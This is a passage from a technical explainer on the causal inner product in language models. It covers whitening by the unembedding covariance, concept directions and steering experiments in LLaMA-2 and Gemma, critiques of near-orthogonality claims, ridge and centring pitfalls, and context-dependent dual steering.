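The entries of D⁻¹ are the variances of the concept scores over the vocabulary. Setting them all to 1 gives every concept the same scale, so one standard deviation of gender counts as much as one of language. Another scale could also be reasonable, such as one that gives more weight to concepts that affect predictions more often.

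For a direction that represents exactly one of the d concepts, the choice of D doesn't affect the token ranking, because Mw always points along that concept's context-side direction and D changes only its length. The choice can change the ranking for a direction that mixes concepts. In the four-word example, the step from "king" to "reine" is the sum of the gender and language directions. With D as the identity, "queen" and "roi" tie for second place, each with a score of 0. If gender counted twice as much, "queen" would score 2 and "roi" −2.

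A direction estimated from a dozen word pairs is always partly mixed with other concepts, so in practice D affects every list somewhat. It also affects the causal cosine, because that cosine divides by lengths that depend on D.

### Do concepts have directions in LLaMA-2?

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. Many are grammatical, such as singular to plural or a verb to its past tense. The others include country to capital, four pairs of languages, and common to uncommon words (such as "bad" to "terrible"). The concepts had between 4 usable pairs (pronoun to possessive) and 63 (singular to plural). Some of the single-token words are also pieces of other words, such as the French word "est" in the English word "estuary", and Park and colleagues could not remove the noise this adds.

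They estimated each concept's direction as the average difference over its pairs. To test whether the pairs agree on a direction, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the others, and projected the left-out difference onto that average using the causal inner product. Including the tested pair in the average would have inflated the agreement. For example, if 13 differences had equal length and were all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine of 0.28 with their average.

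For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The real pairs were much better aligned with their concept's direction than the random ones, except for the concept "thing to part", which had 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats" and does not appear to have a direction.

Thing to colour did pass, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", but perhaps only because colour words have similar vectors. If they do, the difference between any colour word and any other noun will point roughly the same way, whether or not it is the right colour. The names of parts are more varied, so the same effect would not arise with them. Passing the test therefore shows that the differences share a direction, but not that the direction encodes the relation in the concept's name. The test also doesn't compare the causal inner product with the ordinary one.

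### Are separable concepts at right angles?

Park and colleagues next measured the angles between the 27 concept directions. They scaled each direction to length 1 and computed the absolute value of the causal inner product for every pair, which gives the absolute value of a causal cosine. Most values were close to zero. Larger values appeared within groups of related concepts, such as the ten that involve verbs and the four language pairs.

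In one exception, lower case to upper case had noticeable cosines with three of the language pairs but not with French to Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that capitalisation rules explain this, since they are similar in French and Spanish, while German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns. If so, case and language are not perfectly separable in a real vocabulary.

Values near zero are weak evidence by themselves, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The pattern among the larger values and the comparison with ordinary cosines on the same concepts are more convincing.

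Park and colleagues also plotted the scores v₁·u_y and v₂·u_y for all 32,000 tokens as a check on their assumption, with v = Σ⁻¹w for each concept. The scores for male to female and English to French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb forms were correlated. But this check could not have disagreed with the cosines. The covariance of the two scores is

w₁ᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹w₂ = w₁ᵀΣ⁻¹w₂,

which is the causal inner product of the two concept directions. So the check repeats the earlier result in another form. The identity does provide a useful reading of the causal inner product, though: two token-side directions are similar if the vectors Σ⁻¹w₁ and Σ⁻¹w₂ promote the same tokens.

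### Steering from "king" to "queen"

M converts a token-side direction into a context-side one, so Park and colleagues could build steering vectors, Σ⁻¹w, from word pairs alone. They asked ChatGPT-4 for contexts where the next word should be "king", such as "Long live the" and "The lion is the", and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2 also predicted "king". Then they added increasing amounts of a steering vector to the final hidden state and tracked the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

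The male-to-female vector raised the first and left the second almost unchanged. The lowercase-to-uppercase vector did the opposite, and the French-to-Spanish vector had little effect on either. The theory predicts this pattern for separable concepts.

The effect was also strong enough to change the top prediction in the paper's examples. After "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. "Lady" and "woman" also rose into the top five, and "king" dropped out. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top prediction was "queen" at 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it was "woman" at 0.3, with "queen" second.

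These results show that Σ⁻¹w can steer the model, but not that it steers better than w, because Park and colleagues did not report the same intervention with w. A selective steering vector also need not come from word vectors and Σ⁻¹. Nguyen and Leng found the same pattern with vectors they made by averaging normalised differences of hidden states for the same word lists. They added these vectors at LLaMA-2-7B's last layer and tested them in the same 15 contexts. The gender vector shifted the odds towards "queen", the case vector shifted them towards "King", and the French-to-Spanish vector had only a minimal effect.

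Log-odds between chosen words also leave out the rest of the vocabulary. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, cautions that probabilities can change a lot even when particular logit differences stay constant. For example, a steering vector could leave the logit difference between "King" and "king" unchanged while making an unrelated word more likely and both of them less likely.

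Converting a token-side direction to a context-side one multiplies it by Σ⁻¹, which shrinks its components where the vocabulary varies a lot and enlarges them where it varies little. Context-side directions should therefore lie further towards the low-variance end than token-side ones. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports such a contrast, using a score that is positive when a vector is concentrated along high-variance directions. In four small models, differences of unembedding vectors averaged about 0.07 for concept pairs and −0.10 for random pairs. For concept directions taken from hidden states, the average fell from −0.009 at the embedding layer to −0.277 at the final layer. These results fit the theory qualitatively, but many conversions other than Σ⁻¹ would also move directions towards the low-variance end.

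### Ordinary angles in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison between concepts with ordinary cosines and were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were still roughly at right angles. The causal inner product made a visible difference for some concepts. The direction from common to uncommon words had high ordinary cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it, but much lower causal cosines. The English-to-French direction had low ordinary cosines with the other language pairs. Its causal cosines were high with French to German and French to Spanish, but stayed near zero with German to Spanish, which doesn't involve French.

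In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured the relations between concepts, but ordinary cosines did not. The advantage of the causal inner product therefore depends on the model.

Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's starting values or some implicit effect of training favoured token vectors with nearly equal variance in every direction. Nguyen and Leng's measurements support this. For the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA-2, they computed the singular values of the centred token matrix, which are proportional to the standard deviations of the token vectors along the principal axes. Most fell in a narrow range. However, their plot leaves out the top and bottom 1%, or about 80 of the 7B model's 4,096 axes. Those could include a few axes with unusually high variance, where Σ⁻¹ would have the most effect. That might explain why the frequency direction changed so much in a model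 where most angles did not.

The ratio of the highest variance along any axis to the lowest limits how far Σ⁻¹ can turn a direction w. If the ratio is 4, the angle between w and Σ⁻¹w is at most 37 degrees. If the ratio is 100, the angle can reach 79 degrees, and the two vectors may have quite different neighbour lists.

Park and colleagues' tentative explanation for Gemma is that the origin of its token space may be meaningful, because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output. The origin can't be the whole explanation, because moving it shifts every token vector by the same amount, and that shift cancels in the difference between any two. Sharing vectors could still matter if their use as inputs makes them vary much more in some directions than in others.

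### Ranking tokens against a token-side direction

Park and colleagues compared concepts with each other and did not study neighbour lists, but the effect on a list follows from the definitions. For a token-side direction w, the causal score of token y is

wᵀΣ⁻¹u_y = (Σ⁻¹w)·u_y.

The right-hand side is the change in y's logit from adding Σ⁻¹w to the final hidden state. So the causal neighbour list of w is identical to the dot-product neighbour list of the steering vector Σ⁻¹w. This follows from algebra alone, so the list shows which tokens Σ⁻¹w promotes even if the theory's assumptions are false. If the assumptions are true, Σ⁻¹w is the concept's own context-side direction, but otherwise it may represent something else.

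The ordinary dot product w·u_y can also be read as the change in token y's logit from adding w itself to the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues call this addition a "type mismatch" when w is a probe, because a probe's weights are meant for measuring hidden states, not for adding to them. In the four-word example, an ordinary search with w_gender scores "queen" 6 and "reine" 4 because the direction points partly towards English, while the causal search gives them equal scores.

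The causal ranking also stays the same under changes of coordinates that don't affect the model's predictions. When every u_y becomes Au_y + δ, w becomes Aw and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The factors of A cancel in wᵀΣ⁻¹u_y, and δ adds the same amount to every token's score. For example, suppose we halve the first coordinate of the four word vectors, double the second, and shift them all by (1, 0). The ordinary scores become 13.25 for "queen" and 24 for "reine", which reverses their order, but their causal scores remain tied.

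Folding the gain of the final normalisation into the vectors doesn't change the causal ranking, provided that no gain is zero and that w, Σ and the tokens all use the same form, raw or folded. This is because folding multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, which is an invertible change of coordinates. With LayerNorm, folding in the mean subtraction as well makes every token vector's coordinates add up to zero. Σ then has no inverse, so a pseudoinverse, which ignores the direction without any variance, has to replace it.

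### Where the list changes

To see which tokens gain and which lose, we can break the score down along the principal axes of Σ. If e_k is the k-th axis, of length 1, and σ_k² is the variance of the token vectors along it, then

wᵀΣ⁻¹u_y = Σ_k (w·e_k)(u_y·e_k) / σ_k²,

where Σ_k means the sum over all axes. The ordinary dot product is the same sum without the division.

Suppose w has a component of 3 along an axis with variance 9, and a component of 1 along an axis with variance 1. A token one standard deviation out along the first axis gains 3 × 3 = 9 in the dot product, while a token one standard deviation out along the second gains only 1. Under the causal inner product, both gain 1. Switching to the causal inner product therefore raises tokens that stand out along low-variance axes relative to those that stand out along high-variance axes.

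Many vectors v raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by a given amount, because the increase depends only on v·w. Of these, the shortest is parallel to w, while the one that produces the least variance in logit changes across the vocabulary is parallel to Σ⁻¹w. In the four-word example, Σ⁻¹w raises the log-odds by 4, and the variance of the logit changes is 4. The vector parallel to w that raises the log-odds by the same amount gives a variance of 4.16.

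This minimum gives every token equal weight, although in any context a few tokens have most of the probability. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore replace Σ with the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current predictions, and recompute it after each small step. The two matrices are equal only if the model assigns every token the same probability. Σ⁻¹w is thus a reasonable average choice for a neighbour list, which has no context, but it may not be the least disruptive way to steer the model in a given sentence.

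### Frequency in the causal ranking

The causal inner product does not remove token frequency from the ranking, but it makes the remaining influence easy to calculate. A token's average log-probability is h̄·u_y minus a constant, where h̄ is the average final hidden state. Over the whole vocabulary, the covariance between this quantity and the causal scores is

wᵀΣ⁻¹Σh̄ = w·h̄.

If w is an average of word-pair differences, w·h̄ is the average gap in log-probability between the second and first words of the pairs. When this gap is zero, the causal scores are uncorrelated with log-probability across the vocabulary. If the second words are rarer, as French words are in a mostly English model, the scores tend to be higher for rare tokens.

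For the ordinary dot product, the covariance is wᵀΣh̄, which can be far from zero even if the pairs match perfectly in frequency. Choosing pairs of similar frequency therefore works better with the causal inner product. However, the top ten can still contain an excess of rare tokens even when the correlation across the vocabulary is zero.

### Ranking tokens against a context-side direction

A context-side direction v needs no conversion, because v·u_y is already a logit change. Whitening is harmless if both sides receive the right matrix. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, writes the familiar change of coordinates with centring built in, so that each token vector becomes A(u_y − u₀) and each hidden state becomes A⁻ᵀh. Setting A = Σ^(−1/2) and u₀ = μ whitens the tokens, and v then has to change in the same way as h, to Σ^(1/2)v. The score becomes

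(Σ^(1/2)v)·(Σ^(−1/2)(u_y − μ)) = v·u_y − v·μ.

The last term is the same for every token, so the order is exactly the dot-product order.

Multiplying v by Σ^(−1/2), as one would a token-side direction, is an easy mistake. The score then becomes vᵀΣ⁻¹u_y, which converts v to the context side even though it is already there. In the four-word example, the correct steering vector for gender is (0.25, −1.25), and it raises "queen" and "reine" equally. Applying Σ⁻¹ again gives scores of 0.75 for "queen" and 0.875 for "reine", so the ranking favors the French word even though the steering vector doesn't. The mistaken ranking also depends on the coordinates, because changing them transforms v and w in opposite ways and the matrices no longer cancel.

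The mistake is easy to make in code because a stored vector doesn't show which side it came from. If a program stores a whitened copy of the vocabulary, it must multiply a difference of unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) before the search, but a difference of final hidden states or a decoder vector at the last layer by Σ^(1/2). Leaving the query unconverted is also wrong in both cases.

Sometimes a researcher needs v on the token side, for example to measure its angle with a direction built from word pairs. Multiplying v by Σ converts it. A causal search with Σv scores each token y as (Σv)ᵀΣ⁻¹u_y = v·u_y, so it gives the same list as the dot product with v.

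### The causal cosine as a standardised logit

The causal cosine divides the score by the whitened lengths of both vectors. For a context-side v, the squared whitened length is vᵀΣv, which is the variance of v·u_y over the vocabulary. As Nguyen and Leng's formula for this length implies, a steering vector is long in whitened coordinates if it spreads the logits widely, however large or small its own coordinates are. The causal cosine is therefore

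[(v·u_y − v·μ) / s_v] / r_y,

where s_v is the standard deviation of v·u_y over the vocabulary and r_y is the token's whitened norm, the square root of (u_y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u_y − μ). The part in square brackets is the number of standard deviations by which v raises the token's logit above the vocabulary's average change. It has the same order as the dot product, so only r_y can change the ranking.

The squared whitened norm r_y² always averages d, the number of dimensions, over the vocabulary, so a typical whitened norm in LLaMA-2-7B is around 64. A token with that norm and a logit change four standard deviations above average has a causal cosine of 4/64, or about 0.06. Values this small are normal and don't by themselves indicate a poor match. A second token with a logit change five standard deviations above average and a whitened norm of 100 has a causal cosine of 0.05, so it ranks above the first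 by dot product but below it by causal cosine.

A long token vector can have an ordinary whitened norm, r_y, if its length lies along an axis where the whole vocabulary varies widely. Dividing by r_y shrinks scores most for tokens that are far from the average in directions where other tokens hardly differ. r_y is also the largest number of standard deviations above average that any context-side direction could give the token, so the causal cosine measures how close v comes to that maximum. It equals 1 only if v is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹(u_y − μ).

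## Does the causal inner product capture meaning, or only even out the vocabulary?

Park and colleagues treated near-zero causal inner products between separable concepts as support for their theory. Critics objected in 2024 that whitening makes almost any two directions nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, whether or not they mean anything. Near-zero products are therefore weak evidence, and it would be stronger evidence if related concepts overlapped in ways that whitening alone can't explain.

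### Right angles between nonsense categories

The critics concentrated on a later extension of the theory to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. The extension estimates a vector for each category from the whitened vectors of the category's words. It predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their higher-dimensional equivalent). Measurements in Gemma-2B seemed to confirm both predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method covers only single-token concepts, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

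The critics reran the original code with other inputs:

- With emotion words, the vectors for joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.
- With five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects, the same right angles and simplices appeared.
- With real animal categories but a random, untrained unembedding matrix, they appeared again.

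The random matrix is the most damaging of these controls. It contains nothing learned from text, so its right angles can't reflect what the words mean.

The simplices need even less explanation, because a handful of category vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form one. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in one plane form a tetrahedron. It is also easy to find a vector that seems to fit a word list of this size. If 100 token vectors are linearly independent, some direction exists along which all 100 have the same component. A category vector is therefore more convincing if it also fits words that the researchers left out when estimating it.

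### Why whitening produces right angles

The effect is exact when the vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions and the token vectors are linearly independent. Whitening then gives every token the same length and puts every pair at the same angle. Take any group of tokens and call its average m. By symmetry, each token a in the group has the same dot product with m. Since m·m is the average of these dot products, a·m = m·m, and so

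m·(a − m) = 0.

The same is true if a is the average of a smaller group within the larger one. The right angle predicted for "animal" and "mammal" would then appear however words were sorted into groups and subgroups, even by their first two letters.

Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't put every pair of tokens at the same angle. It still reduces their average overlap as far as possible. For two centred token vectors drawn at random, the mean squared dot product is tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes. The mean squared length is tr(Σ), the sum of the variances. The ratio

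tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)²

is roughly the mean squared cosine between tokens. It can't fall below 1/d, and it equals 1/d only when the variance is the same in every direction. With variances of 4 and 1, for example, the ratio is 17/25, or 0.68, and whitening lowers it to 0.5. In 2,048 dimensions the minimum corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.022.

This result limits only the average overlap. Whitened vectors for related words can still overlap strongly if other pairs overlap less, so whitening doesn't necessarily erase meaning.

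The critics also claimed that the definition of a causal inner product would allow one that is zero for every pair of distinct vectors. No such inner product exists, because for any nonzero vector a, the vectors a and 2a are distinct and their inner product is twice the squared length of a, which is positive.

The main objection is that a limited set of concept directions can be perpendicular under an inner product that doesn't capture meaning. In a d-dimensional space, any set of up to d linearly independent directions is perpendicular under some inner product, whether or not the directions mean anything. Finding one that works for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions would therefore prove little. Σ⁻¹ is a more demanding choice, because Park and colleagues computed it from the vocabulary rather than fitting it to the concepts. But most of the 27 directions would probably have been nearly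 perpendicular under Σ⁻¹ even if they had been meaningless.

### Joy, sadness and the authors' reply

According to the critics, the authors replied by email with new results from better controls, which shuffled words between categories of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. This is a suitable control because it keeps the size of each category but destroys its meaning. The authors also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts should make both "joy" and "sad" more likely. If so, there is no reason to expect their vectors to point in opposite directions.

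The right angle between joy and sadness is compatible with the theory, but it doesn't favour either side, because the nonsense categories gave right angles too. The argument that it is compatible is persuasive. A sentence that begins "When she read the letter, she felt" makes both joy words and sadness words more likely than a sentence about plumbing does. The two categories are both emotions but differ in whether the emotion is pleasant, and these two effects could roughly cancel.

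Perpendicular opposites don't rule out steering in both directions, though the critics had argued that they would and remained concerned about it. If the vector for joy is (1, 0) and the vector for sadness is (0, 1), adding their difference, (1, −1), promotes joy and suppresses sadness, and subtracting it does the reverse.

### Do related concepts overlap?

The larger cosines between some of LLaMA-2's concepts are better evidence for the causal inner product. Verb forms overlapped with each other, and so did language pairs. If whitening had simply made everything perpendicular, these overlaps would not stand out against the typical cosine of 0.016 between random directions.

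But some of this overlap could come from the word lists. Suppose the average whitened vectors of the English, French and German lists, ē, f̄ and ḡ, are orthogonal and have equal length. The English-to-French direction is f̄ − ē, and the French-to-German direction is ḡ − f̄. Their dot product is −|f̄|², and each has a squared length of 2|f̄|², so their cosine is −0.5. Random token vectors would give the same value if both directions used the same French words. The real lists overlap only partly, which would make the effect smaller.

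Shared words could explain why English to French overlapped with French to German and French to Spanish in LLaMA-2, but not with German to Spanish. Verb concepts may have the same problem, because "verb to past tense" and "verb to -ing form" can start from the same verbs. A random unembedding matrix with the same word lists would be a good control, since it would keep the effect of shared words and remove everything the model had learned.

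*When Language Representations Interact* makes a larger set of comparisons, covering all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages, plus three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most comparisons between two language pairs with no language in common gave causal inner products near zero, while the larger values followed known relationships between languages. Because whitening can produce near-right angles in high dimensions, the paper treats the larger values as the evidence.

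Of the 378 possible comparisons between the 28 pairs, 168 involve a shared language and could overlap because of shared words, so the other 210 are more informative. The study also found a link between German and capital letters, as Park and colleagues had in LLaMA-2. This link is hard to explain by shared words, and it fits German's rule of capitalising nouns, which suggests that whitening preserves at least some real relationships.

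The four Germanic languages in the study also formed a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to a vector for the whole family. As with the nonsense categories, neither result is surprising. The distances within the tetrahedron are more informative because similar languages were closer together, though this may partly reflect similar spelling, and the word lists contain only single-token words. Adding the language directions to hidden states shifted the log-odds of individual words as expected but gave only limited control over longer generated text.

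*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) suggests that hierarchical structure doesn't need the causal inner product. The paper derives that structure from how often words appear near each other. It predicts that, for balanced parts of the WordNet hierarchy, the main axes of variation among word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. The study finds this pattern in static word vectors and in language models, and concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concepts.

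If the same order holds in the whole vocabulary, whitening would weaken broad distinctions relative to narrow ones. Suppose the axis that separates animals from plants has a variance of 9, and the axis that separates birds from mammals has a variance of 1. Whitening would give both a variance of 1. A search with a bird-related direction might then place "bat" lower relative to "oak" under the causal inner product than under the dot product, because being an animal would count for less.

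### Real axes against random ones

Σ consists of principal axes and the variances along them. If the causal inner product captures meaning, the axes should matter. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* by replacing the real axes with random ones and keeping the variances the same.

To transport a concept from one language to another, they took its direction in the first language, whitened it with a matrix computed from that language's tokens, rotated it to match the second language, and reversed the whitening with the second language's matrix. They then measured the cosine between the result and the concept direction found directly in the second language. The baseline used only a rotation.

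| Whitening matrix | Share of comparisons won against the baseline | Mean gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real axes, real variances | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random axes, real variances | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The test covered 68 combinations of 17 models and four language pairs, with five random sets of axes. Real and random axes did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening came from damping the high-variance directions, regardless of what those directions represent.

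The test provides little evidence against the causal inner product, because neither version of whitening improved meaningfully on the baseline. Random axes can match the real ones simply because whitening didn't help with the task. Languages might also differ in ways that a rotation can't correct, which would make transport fail even if the causal inner product worked well within each language.

The transport formula may apply the wrong whitening under Park and colleagues' theory. It multiplies the transported vectors by Σ^(−1/2), which is correct for token-side vectors. But these vectors appear to have been differences of hidden states, which are context-side and, according to the theory, should be multiplied by Σ^(1/2).

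The matrix was also uncentred, and the reported results used a ridge term, a constant λ = 0.1 added to the variance along every axis. If a model's token vectors have a length of about 1 in 2,048 dimensions, their average squared component along an axis is about 0.0005. A ridge of 0.1 in the same units would be 200 times larger and would remove almost all of the whitening. That would explain why both versions were nearly identical to the baseline.

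A token search would test the axes more directly. Averaging Σ⁻¹ over many random sets of axes, with the variances held fixed, gives a multiple of the identity matrix, so searches with random axes would give the ordinary dot-product score plus noise. If neighbour lists from the real axes were more coherent than those from both the random axes and the ordinary dot product, that would be evidence that the real axes capture meaning.

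### Where concepts lie among the axes

Acharya and colleagues also measured where concept directions lie among the axes of their matrix. The measure takes the axes in order, from highest variance to lowest, until they account for half of a direction's squared length, and reports the share of the vocabulary's variance that those axes hold. For a random direction, this share averaged 75.8% across the 17 models. For differences of hidden states, it was 92.6%, so the other half of the squared length lay in axes that hold the remaining 7.4% of the variance.

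Concept directions were about as spread out as random ones in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, but leaned towards high-variance axes in OLMoE-1B-7B. There, they reached half their length at 62.0% of the variance, compared with 73.6% for random directions.

Subtracting the hidden states for two related words can remove whatever they share, which might push the difference away from high-variance axes. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with probes and the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders, using a score that is negative when a direction leans towards low-variance axes. Probes in Qwen2.5-3B averaged −0.185, close to the −0.175 average for random directions in the same model. Probe weights are also token-side, so they are a poor check on a claim about context-side directions. The decoder vectors are context-side and scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in Gemma and Llama models. The random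 scores listed for Qwen models range from −0.16 to −0.21, so chance may also explain some of that effect.

On the token side, word-pair averages tended in the opposite direction, unlike differences between random tokens. Part of this contrast may also be an artefact. Because the matrix is uncentred, one of its strongest axes can point largely along μ, which cancels in any difference between tokens. This cancellation affects meaningful and random pairs alike, so it can't explain why the meaningful pairs scored higher.

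The effect of a causal search on the neighbour list depends on which side the vector comes from. With a token-side w, the search shrinks the high-variance components where much of the concept seems to lie, so the list depends more on the low-variance components. If the theory is right, these components help separate the concept from others, and Σ⁻¹w is the direction that the model uses on the context side. If the low-variance components mostly reflect the particular words in the sample, whitening makes the list worse. A context-side v often leans towards low-variance axes already, so applying Σ⁻¹ to it by mistake exaggerates that lean.

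Some evidence suggests that the high-variance axes have more to do with grammar than the low-variance ones. In six of eight models, a classifier predicted a word's part of speech better from the top tenth of the axes than from the bottom tenth, though only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the two Qwen2.5 models, the bottom tenth gave better predictions. Whitening may therefore reduce the weight of grammatical similarity in a nearest-token list, but probably not by much.

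Acharya and colleagues also steered five models with separate parts of the same concept directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the part in the top tenth of the axes by variance raised perplexity by 4.8% at one steering strength, while the part in the bottom tenth raised it by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no consistent advantage for low-variance steering. At the last layer, a difference in this direction would follow from simple algebra, because moving the final hidden state by one unit along an axis changes the logits across the vocabulary with a variance equal to that axis's σ². However, the experiment added the vectors at four earlier layers, so the later layers could have altered this relationship.

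### Why small variances cause trouble

Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance along each axis, so it can greatly amplify components where the variance is tiny. The condition number of Σ, its largest variance divided by its smallest, measures how extreme this can be. Acharya and colleagues report condition numbers from about 2,600 in Qwen3-0.6B to 284,000 in Mistral-7B. At 2,600, Σ⁻¹ could turn a direction by almost 88 degrees in the worst case.

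These figures exaggerate the usual effect because they depend on only the two most extreme axes. Gemma-2-2B has a condition number of about 160,000, but the top tenth of its axes hold 39.8% of the variance and the bottom tenth hold 1.6%, so the average variance per axis differs by a factor of about 25. In Qwen2.5-3B, that factor is about 10. The highest values in the uncentred matrices may also partly reflect μ. The researchers attribute the differences between models mainly to vocabulary size, but JetMoE-8B has the same 32,000-token vocabulary size as Mistral and a condition number of only 3,700.

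Suppose w has a real component of 3 along an axis with variance 9 and an error of 0.5 along an axis with variance 0.25. For a token one standard deviation out along both axes, the real component adds 9 to the ordinary dot product and the error adds only 0.25, so the error hardly affects the list of nearest tokens. Under the causal inner product each adds 1, so the error affects the list as much as the concept does.

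We can estimate which tokens this affects most. Suppose a researcher averages n word-pair differences, and the errors in each difference are spread over the axes in the same way as the vocabulary. The error in w then has covariance sΣ/n, where s reflects how much the pairs vary. The resulting error in token y's centred causal score has variance

(s/n)(u_y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹(u_y − μ) = s r_y²/n,

where r_y is the token's whitened norm. Tokens with large whitened norms therefore have the noisiest scores, and with only a dozen word pairs some of them may reach the top of the list by chance. The causal cosine divides each score by r_y, which makes the expected error the same for every token.

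A ridge term limits the amplification by replacing Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

| Variance along the axis | Weight without a ridge | Weight with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.90 |

The ridge barely changes the weights of axes whose variance is well above λ, and it prevents any weight from exceeding 1/λ. As λ increases, the ranking approaches that of the ordinary dot product. Adding a ridge also loses one of the main advantages of the causal inner product, that its ranking doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ but leaves λI unchanged. The same λ can also have very different effects in two models whose token vectors differ in length.

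Leaving out the centring causes a separate problem. The matrix then becomes Σ + μμᵀ, and its inverse gives token y the score

wᵀΣ⁻¹u_y − c μᵀΣ⁻¹u_y, where c = wᵀΣ⁻¹μ / (1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

The second term changes the ranking unless w and μ are at right angles under the causal inner product. Since μ has no effect on the model's predictions, this change is hard to justify. A reader comparing causal neighbour lists from two papers should check whether both used a centred matrix and how large a ridge they added.

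### What a whitened norm measures

The whitened norm r_y affects both the noise in a causal score and the causal cosine. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) studies what this norm measures, but in models that encode images and captions, not in the unembedding vectors of language models.

In an experiment on 5,000 image vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the 95 highest-variance directions accounted for 66% of the average squared norm before whitening and 12% afterwards. Whitening gives each of the model's 768 dimensions the same average contribution, and 95 is 12% of 768. The same algebra applies to a vocabulary. After whitening, the top tenth of the axes contributes one tenth of the average squared norm, however much of the original variance it held. Most of r_y therefore comes from directions that contributed little before.

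In the image encoders, the whitened norm mainly measured how unusual an image was. It had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the image's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours. The ordinary norm, by contrast, tended to be larger for typical images. If token vectors behave the same way, dividing by r_y pushes unusual tokens down the list. That could remove glitch tokens, but it could also demote a rare word that fits the concept well.

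Whitening also doesn't make the vectors equally long. In CLIP, the whitened norms of the images had a mean of 27.43 and a standard deviation of 3.92, about 14% of the mean. The ordinary norms varied by only about 4%, partly because they included an offset shared by all the images. If the whitened coordinates had been normally distributed, the standard deviation of the whitened norms would have been about 0.65. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the excess to a scale that differs between images and stretches or shrinks many low-variance components together. If the whitened norms in a vocabulary varied by 14%, the causal inner product and the causal cosine would often choose different top tokens.

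### A geometry that depends on the context

Σ weights every token equally in every context. Park, Nief and colleagues instead make lengths and angles depend on the model's current next-token predictions, so that two hidden states are close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities.

The derivation starts with log Z, the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum. Its gradient with respect to h is the average token vector under the model's predictions:

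φ(h) = Σ_y P(y | h) u_y,

where Σ_y means the sum over all tokens. They call φ(h) the dual coordinate of h. As in the derivation for information gain, the second derivatives of log Z form a covariance matrix, here Cov(u | h), the covariance of the token vectors under the model's predictions.

Given a probe w for a concept, dual steering adds w to φ(h) instead of to h. For a small change Δh, the change in φ is approximately Cov(u | h)Δh. Setting this equal to εw, where ε is a small number, gives

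Δh = ε Cov(u | h)⁻¹ w.

If every token has the same probability, φ(h) is μ and Cov(u | h) is Σ, so the step becomes εΣ⁻¹w. The causal inner product is therefore the special case of a uniform prediction. A model whose unembedding has no bias terms would make this prediction if its final hidden state were zero, but real hidden states are far from zero.

We can also derive this step by finding the Δh that raises w·h by a given amount while changing the predictions least. For a small Δh, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ΔhᵀCov(u | h)Δh, so the step with the smallest divergence is parallel to Cov(u | h)⁻¹w. Park, Nief and colleagues prove a version of this for large changes.

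A small example shows how much the context can matter. Suppose the only tokens are "father" (−1, 0), "mother" (1, 0) and "friend" (0.5, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 after "He is my". The direction from "father" to "mother" is w = (2, 0). Each method below changes the hidden state until "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

| Method | P(father) | P(mother) | P(friend) |
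|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Add a multiple of w | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Add a multiple of Σ⁻¹w | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.273 |
| Dual steering | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |

Adding w makes "friend" the most likely token, because its vector points partly towards "mother". Adding Σ⁻¹w leaves the logit of "friend" unchanged, but its probability still rises because the combined weight of "father" and "mother" falls. Dual steering keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.15, because adding 0.375w to φ(h) moves a probability of 0.375 from "father" to "mother".

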